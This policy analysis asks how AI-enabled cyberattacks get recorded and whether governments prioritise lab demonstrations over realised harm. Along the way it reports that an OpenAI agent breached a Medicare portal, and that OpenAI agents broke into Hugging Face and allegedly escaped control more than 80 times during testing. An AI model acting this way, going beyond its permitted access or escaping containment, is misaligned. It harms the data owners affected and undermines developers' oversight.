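The people affected by an incident may wait months to learn of it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so neither California's nor New York's definition would clearly have covered the breach.

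Even if one had, the report would have gone to an American state office, with no duty to tell the Australian government. Reporting deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. The roughly three months between the breach and the notification don't by themselves show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to tell anyone. A 72-hour rule would help only if OpenAI was slow to tell.

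Faster and broader reports would not inform the public if the authorities kept them confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. New York does the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The yearly summaries will omit the names that would let a researcher match a report to an attack in the news.

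### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are an exception because they are compulsory and public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause.

They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, such as security weaknesses, fraud and discrimination. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

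For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether its latest filings before the incident mentioned that type of risk, and whether its next one did.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
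| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). The count covers only securities filings, so it would exclude a company that described an incident on its website but not to investors.

Matching by type of risk favors companies, because a filing that warns of "security vulnerabilities" in AI counts as disclosure even if it mentions neither the product nor anything like the event. The researchers checked 94 matches by hand. In 89 of them, the passage did describe the harm that occurred, but almost half of those relied on a general sentence about all of the company's AI. The method can show that a company never raised a subject, but not that it foresaw an incident, gave investors a useful warning or did anything to prevent the harm.

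The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of incidents that companies had not covered by their next regular filing falls from 50% to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI counts, it falls to 26%. A stricter comparison of the wording would raise the share. The study did not check later filings, so companies may have covered some of these incidents afterwards.

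Disclosure has improved quickly. Companies left out the type of risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, they left it out in 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that much of this harm never appears in the company's accounts. For example, when criminals run deepfake advertisements on a social network, the network's users lose the money.

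The hospital theft would probably not appear in the study, because the study links each incident to the AI system's provider or deployer, not to the victim, and leaves out companies without SEC filings. That excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Alphabet was the only company studied that was linked to more incidents than OpenAI. The study also covers warnings about future risks, not the separate duty to report a material breach within four business days. It is therefore good evidence that filings are a poor record of AI harm in general, but weak evidence about AI-enabled hacking.

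### A question about AI on the breach form

The simplest way to make the record fuller would be to ask victims whether the attacker used AI. CISA had an opportunity to add this question in November 2026, when it released a more detailed incident reporting form. The form now has questions about malware, deception, hacking techniques and insiders, and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe the attacker's actions. Mascellino's account of the changes does not mention a question about AI.

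Forms designed for AI incidents have the opposite gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) examined a common format from the OECD with 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm and how. None focused on the attacker or the weakness they exploited. The paper is mainly about attacks on AI systems, but a form that lacks these fields is just as poor a record of attacks that use AI.

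A yes-or-no question would produce misleading data, because many victims cannot tell. The form would need at least four answers:

- an AI company's records or recovered prompts confirm it
- traces of the attack suggest it
- an investigation found no sign of it
- nobody investigated

Suppose 1,000 breach reports contain 50 answers of the first two kinds, 150 of the third and 800 of the fourth. Dividing the 50 by all 1,000 reports gives 5%, while dividing by the 200 that somebody investigated gives 25%. Either figure could be wrong, since victims are more likely to investigate an unusual attack. Publishing the count for each of the four kinds would stop readers from treating 800 unknowns as 800 attacks without AI.

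Filling in the field would take little effort, but finding the answer could be expensive. A small hospital that has just restored its systems may not want to pay investigators to find out which tools the thief used. Making the question compulsory without requiring an investigation would keep costs down, but many of the answers would be "nobody investigated".

Victims could also have a reason to blame AI, since losing to a supposedly sophisticated attack may look better than losing to a stolen password. Compulsory statements can also become routine. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on a 2011 SEC guideline, after which companies began to warn of cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. Asking for the evidence behind each answer would reduce both problems.

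### Combining logs with evidence from victims

When a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital, the hospital has traces of the attack and the AI company has the criminal's requests, but neither may realise that the other holds evidence of the same event. The Attack Surface proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to collect and connect warning signs from AI developers, cloud companies and others whose systems agents use. The proposal is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools information about online scams.

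In the hospital case, the security firm could submit the times of the break-in, the network addresses the attacker used and samples of malicious code. The AI company could search its logs for the same code or for the hospital's name. A match would confirm the suspected use of AI and could reveal other victims. The exchange could also link the parts of an attack that a criminal had split between several companies' models.

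Such an exchange would not cover models that attackers run on their own computers. For those, The Attack Surface suggests better forensic tools and honeypots, which are decoy systems designed to attract AI agents and record what they do. A honeypot doesn't need cooperation from a victim or an AI company, but it works only on attackers who fail to recognise it, and it records attempted attacks rather than harm.

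For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important improvement to AI security and the sixth most cost-effective. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations. The ranking is based on informed opinion, not on measurements of what existing exchanges have achieved.

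Bieringer and colleagues recommend that an independent third party oversee reports about the security of AI systems, partly because developers treat models and data as trade secrets. An exchange for sharing information about attacks would have to protect trade secrets too, as well as privacy, since a criminal's conversation with the model might contain patients' records. Participants could start by sharing only technical traces, and release conversations to investigators once the traces match.

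The states will also need a way to share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. That would let officials in California learn of a report filed in New York, but it would not by itself give the public any more information.

### One coded entry for each operation

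Researchers could improve the public record without waiting for new laws by building a dataset with one entry per operation, rather than per news story or company report. Coders would record each operation's victim and outcome, which stages the AI carried out, who discovered the attack and how strong the evidence is. They would record demonstrations and evaluation incidents in the same format but label them separately.

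*AI Hacking Incidents* grades evidence and autonomy, so much of this work is already done. The main additions would be comparable data on harm, a fixed rule for splitting or merging events, and the demonstrations the dataset leaves out. A researcher could then compare attention to attacks with attention to demonstrations without reconciling several databases.

Language models make the coding much cheaper. In the study of company filings, two models agreed almost perfectly on the type of risk but less consistently on which organisation had deployed the system. Questions such as whether the AI chose the target may be at least as hard, so people would need to check a sample and publish how often the coders disagreed.

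The larger weakness is that a better dataset can only organise what somebody has disclosed, so it would help at only the last of the four stages at which attacks go unrecorded.

### Secrecy, liability and overload

Organisations have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A detailed report could show other criminals which methods work or which traces investigators look for. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, which makes victims more willing to submit them. California and New York apply similar reasoning to developers.

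But confidentiality has a drawback, because public embarrassment can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A compromise would be to keep a report confidential for a fixed period, perhaps until the victim had repaired the weakness, and then publish a version without technical details.

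Fear of liability, like secrecy, gives companies a reason to say as little as the law allows. Lawyers for the 200,000 patients would want to see anything the hospital or the AI developer had written about the theft, and the hospital and the developer would know this when writing it. Legislators could stop courts from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. If the protection also covered the facts, a company could report an incident mainly to escape responsibility for it.

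Companies already complain about how much reporting ordinary cyber incidents require. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains that a single incident at a power or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Many of the comments on CISA's proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and fewer overlapping duties. The White House says it has paid close attention to fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Adding an AI question to an existing form would increase this burden far less than creating a separate report.

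Reports can also overload the authorities that receive them. If Anthropic had sent a separate report on each of the 832 malicious accounts it studied over a year, officials would have received 16 a week from one company, many about attacks that may never have happened. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California still has to decide how to sort incident information and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

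Developers could report confirmed thefts and disruptions individually and the rest as quarterly totals. Large developers in California already submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, so the state could collect these totals on the same schedule. Counts of banned accounts, attempted attacks and confirmed victims would reveal little about any one customer, but would give researchers the first regular figures on how often attackers use commercial models.

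### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete list of attacks would not show whether AI was making each attempt more dangerous. Thefts could increase because attackers succeed more often or because they try more often. In a partial list, thefts could also appear to increase because victims report more of them.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these explanations. The analyst first writes a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For hospitals, the question might be how many AI-enabled attempts to break into American hospitals end in the theft of patient records each year. The analyst then estimates the harm, *H*, and the exposure, *E*, for two periods. In this example, *H* is the number of thefts and *E* is the number of attempts, so *H* divided by *E* is the share of attempts that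 succeed.

The direction of the two trends determines the category:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Steady or rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Steady or falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Steady or rising | Protection for those still at risk |
| Receding | Steady or falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

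Suppose thefts rise from 40 to 60 while attempts double from 1,000 to 2,000. The number of thefts is up by half, but the success rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, so the category is "mitigating". If attempts had risen only to 1,200, the rate would have reached 5% and the category would be "escalating". The "mitigating" label could give false comfort, because 20 more hospitals lost their records. Officials who have to help victims need the total as well as the rate.

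The method also accounts for uncertainty. Suppose each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so that the first year's thefts probably lie between 20 and 80. If the errors are distributed as the paper assumes, there is about a one-in-three chance that the success rate rose instead of falling. If the plausible range for a number spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

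Exposure is the harder number to find for AI-enabled attacks. Public databases record some thefts but very few failed attempts, and nobody publishes a count of attempts against hospitals. Quarterly figures from AI companies, combined with counts of the attacks hospitals blocked, would give at least a rough estimate.

A comparison between two periods still shows the correct rate of change if the record misses the same share of incidents in both. If thefts rise from 40 to 60 and a database captures one in 20 each year, it records two and then three, which is still a 50% increase. If a new reporting rule raises the second year's share to one in five, the database records 12 thefts instead of three, and the 50% increase looks like a sixfold one. Any of these repairs could therefore make attacks appear to surge when it first takes effect. Agencies could limit the confusion by also publishing the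 count under the old rules for the first year or two.

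## Do governance priorities follow demonstrations rather than realised harm?

A fuller record of attacks would help governments and companies decide which dangers to tackle first, but they have to spend their money before anyone compiles it. Their priorities are skewed if moving some of that money or staff time to a different danger would prevent more expected harm, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

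To prove skew under this definition, a critic would need to know how much officials spend on each danger and how much harm an extra dollar would prevent, given what officials could have known at the time. Counting speeches or warnings about AI tests would not be enough.

### A choice between fraud and a rare disaster

Suppose an agency has $10 million to spend (all figures in this example are invented). It could fight AI-assisted fraud that costs the public $100 million a year, and cut those losses by 20%. Or it could protect essential services from an attack that would cost $5 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, and reduce that chance by 15%, to 1.7%.

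| Use of the $10 million | Expected yearly loss | Reduction | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Rare attack, if the chance is 2% | $100 million | 15% | $15 million |
| Rare attack, if the chance is 4% | $200 million | 15% | $30 million |

Fraud is the better choice if the chance of an unprecedented attack is below about 2.7%, and the rare attack is the better choice if the chance is higher. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 2% from 4%, so two careful officials could choose differently without a headline having misled either of them.

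A demonstration can justify changing the estimate. If a test convinces the agency that the chance is 4% instead of 2%, the agency should move the money away from fraud, even though fraud still costs the public as much as before. The move would be a mistake if the test left out defences that real targets have.

Savings per dollar also tend to shrink as spending grows, because agencies usually start with the easiest improvements. If a second $10 million for fraud would save only $8 million, an agency that has already spent the first should put the next $10 million into preventing the rare attack, even at 2%. Unequal spending on two dangers is therefore not skew in itself. Since both of the original options save more than they cost, an agency that could obtain $20 million should pay for both.

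The calculation gives a dollar lost the same weight whether the victim is a pensioner or a bank. Officials may reasonably reject that and give more weight to fraud against individuals.

### What prompted official action in 2026

Nobody appears to have published the spending figures needed to do this calculation for AI-enabled attacks. Official announcements are a poor substitute, but they show what governments were reacting to.

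| Date in 2026 | Official action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 April | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet bank heads | Claude Mythos Preview's test results |
| Mid-April | European Central Bank warns banks | The same results |
| 28 April | California's cybersecurity centre issues a warning | The same results, and unauthorised access to the model |
| June | US Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Reportedly, hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview |
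| 23 July | British and American government testers publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 | A Chinese company's release of the model |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve records | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation of OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 26 October | US cybersecurity agency CISA orders federal agencies to fix two flaws in PHP | Evidence that attackers were exploiting them |
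| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and other test incidents |

Only CISA's order responded to hostile attacks. This is weaker evidence that officials follow demonstrations than it looks, because the table lists prominent reactions to prominent events. Police forces and consumer agencies work on fraud every day with budgets that existed before ChatGPT, and they don't announce a new measure each time a criminal clones a voice. Most public money could go to ordinary crime without any of it appearing in the table.

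The Commerce Department's directive was the most forceful of the early measures. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it required Anthropic to have a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski call security the ostensible reason, so the test results may not fully explain the decision.

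California's April warning had much milder consequences. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It listed Anthropic, two security firms and Reuters as its sources. It cited no independent test of the model, although Britain's AI Security Institute had carried one out.

The warning gave conventional advice. It advised state bodies to require a second proof of identity at login, change default passwords, and take administrators' control pages off the public internet. Over the next 30 to 90 days, they were to patch serious flaws faster and divide their networks so that an intruder could not move freely. These measures also help against criminals who do not use Mythos. JadePuffer, for example, got in through an exposed server and collected passwords there.

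Researchers who counted official documents would class the California warning as attention to a demonstration. But any agency that followed the advice spent its money mostly on defences against ordinary attacks. To find out whether priorities are skewed, researchers would have to look at how agencies spent their budgets, because the event that prompted a warning can be a poor guide to whom the warning protects.

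### California's case against OpenAI

Officials took longer to act on the Hugging Face break-in than on Mythos, but they took stronger action. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), Iowa's attorney general led the group of 15 that wrote to the company two weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The difference in speed is weak evidence of what officials prioritise, because they can issue a warning within days but need evidence to sue.

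The complaint covers much more than one break-in. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and obstructing the investigation.

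In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputed the framing, saying the state appeared to be singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, and the ordered changes would matter far more. A court could count violations differently.

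Known harm at Hugging Face was modest. The company says the agents accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta's case therefore also relies on the incident as evidence that much greater harm could follow, including danger to critical infrastructure.

One reason for the suit, largely unrelated to laboratory demonstrations, may be that OpenAI is a known company that a California court can order to change its behaviour, whereas the people behind JadePuffer and the Mexican breach are unidentified. If prosecutors act where they can find a defendant, official action will concentrate on AI developers even when criminals do more damage. Giving crime a higher priority would not be enough to close that gap in enforcement.

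### What makes a developer take precautions

AI developers set priorities too, partly through safety frameworks, which are policies that match precautions to how dangerous a model is. Before release, a developer has to rely mostly on tests, because outsiders have not had a chance to misuse the model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its test results, before anyone had reported an attack that used it.

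Once people are using a model, observed misuse triggers other measures. Anthropic banned accounts after it saw their owners attempting attacks. OpenAI changed its testing after the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, the changes include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

These examples suggest that developers need both kinds of evidence, although they come from the companies' decisions, not from a comparison of their frameworks' wording. A company that waited for misuse would learn that a model was dangerous only after releasing it. Looking only at test scores could also lead a company to overlook weaknesses in the test environment, since a hacking score measures what the model can do, not how well the company has contained it.

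### The case that priorities are skewed

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the most direct argument against concentrating on demonstrations. It calls fears of AI systems that discover and exploit unknown flaws "understandable, but misplaced", and argues that the urgent problem is AI making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people. Defenders who prepare mainly for unknown flaws could neglect familiar threats such as stolen passwords.

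CSIS cites figures from security companies. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. In one dataset, 82% of the intrusions recorded in 2025 used no malware, and weaknesses in logins and accounts played a material part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. According to CSIS, moderately skilled groups gain most from AI, since they know enough to correct a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large campaigns.

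The article also cites a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike, an 89% rise between 2024 and 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That wording doesn't establish whether AI played a part in each attack, and the withdrawn MIT ransomware paper had the same central flaw. The figures on malware and logins cover all intrusions, not only those involving AI. They are good evidence for spending on login security, but they don't measure how AI has changed the threat.

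CSIS urges policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases. Its description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" is out of date after JadePuffer and the autumn campaigns. Its advice on passwords holds up better, because agents also use stolen passwords. The article gives reason to worry that priorities are skewed, but it has no figures on government or company spending to show that they are.

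Woodward and Rogoyski instead criticise regulators for concentrating on the terms on which companies release models and giving too little attention to how organisations deploy and contain them. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view because it happened during a developer's own test, so no rule about public release would have prevented it. Any organisation can also improve containment on its own systems without owning an advanced model or needing a licence.

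This argument also has weaknesses. Containment and capability are hard to separate, because a less capable model would probably not have found the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents out. The article also dates from August, and California's suit in November accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments. At least one government has therefore since turned to the neglected problem, though only after outsiders had been affected.

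Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that commercial pressure also affects what people worry about. AI companies need huge investments and have few lasting advantages over each other, so announcing that a model is dangerous can also serve as advertising. If officials take such announcements at face value, companies could influence public priorities by choosing which results to publish. The suspicion is reasonable, but the article does not trace any official decision to commercial pressure.

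### The case for acting before harm occurs

Waiting for real attacks before acting on a danger is risky if the relevant ability spreads faster than defenders can respond. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. No public model had yet completed the whole attack, and a full attempt cost about £65.

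Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated company network in April. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with a promise to make its weights downloadable by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the joint British and American assessment of that model:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step company network, attempts completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
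| Average step reached on that network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Chrome engine flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public would have got less help from those models than the table implies. A model that anyone could soon download therefore had a less reliable version of an ability that one company had restricted in April. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or cut off users by closing their accounts.

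Preparation also takes time. Public bodies often have long patching cycles because taking a service offline affects the people who depend on it. If an agency needs six months to replace an old system and attackers need three to acquire a new ability, the agency has to start before the first attack.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends attention to unlikely disasters on the general principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The paper replies to critics of attention to human extinction, but the principle applies equally to the $5 billion attack in the invented example.

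On its own, the principle only identifies which dangers deserve a closer look. Agencies can't fund measures against every conceivable disaster, so they still have to ask how much a given measure would reduce the risk. Early measures can also cause harm. The Commerce Department's directive cut off organisations in allied countries that may have been using the models for defence, and Kimi K3 still appeared a few weeks later.

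### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 involving PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, shows how hard it is to judge early action in hindsight. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could turn them into an attack at the time.

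In 2026 researchers at Calif used AI to help develop exploits for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. They privately reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the PHP programming language. The largest web-hosting companies received fixes over several months, and the foundation planned to publish them for everyone else on 21 October.

Some details became public early. *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of expert statements (Tsai, 2026), quotes Amazon's finding that somebody had tried an exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Many sites went into maintenance mode before or during the update. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks and Japanese banks had gone offline. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no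 successful attempt.

On 23 October, dozens of experts similarly told Greig (2026) that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). The security firm Sophos had reported a successful attack and then withdrawn the report. Two days later, Palo Alto Networks withdrew its own claim that the flaws had let attackers into a European government agency (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

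Small numbers of confirmed break-ins began to appear that weekend, and a researcher recorded several on decoy servers. On Monday 26 October, CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until Thursday to act. The catalogue is a case of official priorities following real attacks, because CISA adds a flaw on evidence of exploitation, not on a laboratory result.

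Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. The security firm Dream described a more serious campaign. Its researchers said that an attacker had found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets and broken into 24. Two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream also found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and Chinese AI models. CISA declined to comment on the report.

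The mass break-ins that many experts had feared did not happen in those first days. Whittaker, who had expected them, credits the private distribution of patches but also says that the flaws were difficult to exploit. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai links to, says the difficulty is that an attack has to hit the same "slot" on the server. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website every new visitor changes the order of the slots.

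How much the emergency work achieved depends on which explanation is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers broke into 500 servers. If the flaws were easy to exploit, they might have broken into 50,000 without the patches, so patching prevented 49,500 break-ins. If the flaws were hard to exploit, they might have broken into only 600 without the patches, so patching prevented 100. Investigators would find the same 500 break-ins in both cases. Successful prevention leaves little evidence because nobody can observe the attacks it stopped.

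The difficulty of the attack probably explains much of the calm. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the flaws still threatened millions of websites and servers. If patches alone had been holding them back, attackers should have been compromising unpatched servers in large numbers. Early patching could still have helped, since it protected the largest hosting companies and reduced the reward for building a better exploit.

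Whether the response was proportionate remains an open question. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether there had been a real emergency. The shutdowns hurt banks' customers and site owners. A full assessment would weigh that harm against the break-ins avoided and consider what people knew on 21 October, when exploits were circulating and nobody could be sure how well they worked.

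The bugs of 2024 illustrate the opposite mistake. Maintainers had no working demonstration of an attack, so they left the bugs in place until somebody built one. Fixing them earlier might have avoided some of the emergency, but Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is badly short of money. An organisation in that position has to choose which bugs to fix, and proof that an attack works is one of the few ways to choose.

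### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harm?

Critics of AI companies have long made a broader version of the skew argument. They say that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts from existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into steps. One step is that such talk leads political leaders to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

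For several steps of the argument, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the alleged effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harm. For example, they accept that investment in AI rose sharply but find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. The same questions apply to hacking. Even if officials discuss demonstrations more, the demonstrations may not be the cause, and work on real attacks may not suffer.

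Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's extinction-level risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants in the February experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May experiment instead rated how likely the outcomes were and how much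 they would matter, and those in the June experiment rated all three.

As expected, headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The next table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Question about immediate harms | First estimate | June experiment |
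|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results because, with so many tests, some will look meaningful by chance. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Of the increases, only the one in February remained significant.

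Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, consistent distraction effect from a single set of headlines, but they can't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of coverage. The immediate harms covered in the experiments did not centre on hacking, and the headlines did not describe laboratory tests.

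A separate study suggests that nearby harms also get more of people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. If politicians simply followed voters, they would tend to prioritise present harm.

### Why institutions may behave differently

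Some readers thought the experiments settled the whole dispute. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim is false. That is plausible for an individual answering a survey. Someone can rate extinction as a 7 and still rate fraud as a 9, and learning about one danger may make a person more alert to the other.

An institution has to divide a fixed number of working hours. Suppose an agency has 80 people investigating fraud and 20 testing AI models, and its director moves 20 investigators to testing after an alarming demonstration. All 100 employees could still say in a survey that fraud is the more urgent problem, yet the agency would be doing a quarter less work on it. If a legislature paid for 20 new testers instead, the work on fraud would continue as before.

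An institution's priorities can also differ from those of the average survey respondent. A few senior officials may set them after a briefing from an AI company. Laws and internal rules can also set priorities in advance, as CISA's catalogue does for software flaws. Demonstrations could therefore strongly affect priorities in a finance ministry but have no effect in a police force, even if the employees of both hold the same opinions.

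Staffing records would provide more direct evidence than surveys. Researchers could compare how many hours financial regulators spent on fraud and on AI models in the months before and after Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026. They would also need records from countries where regulators reacted less, to account for changes already under way. If work on fraud fell only where officials had reacted strongly, the demonstration probably displaced it. Researchers would still have to estimate whether the lost work would have prevented more harm than the work that replaced it.
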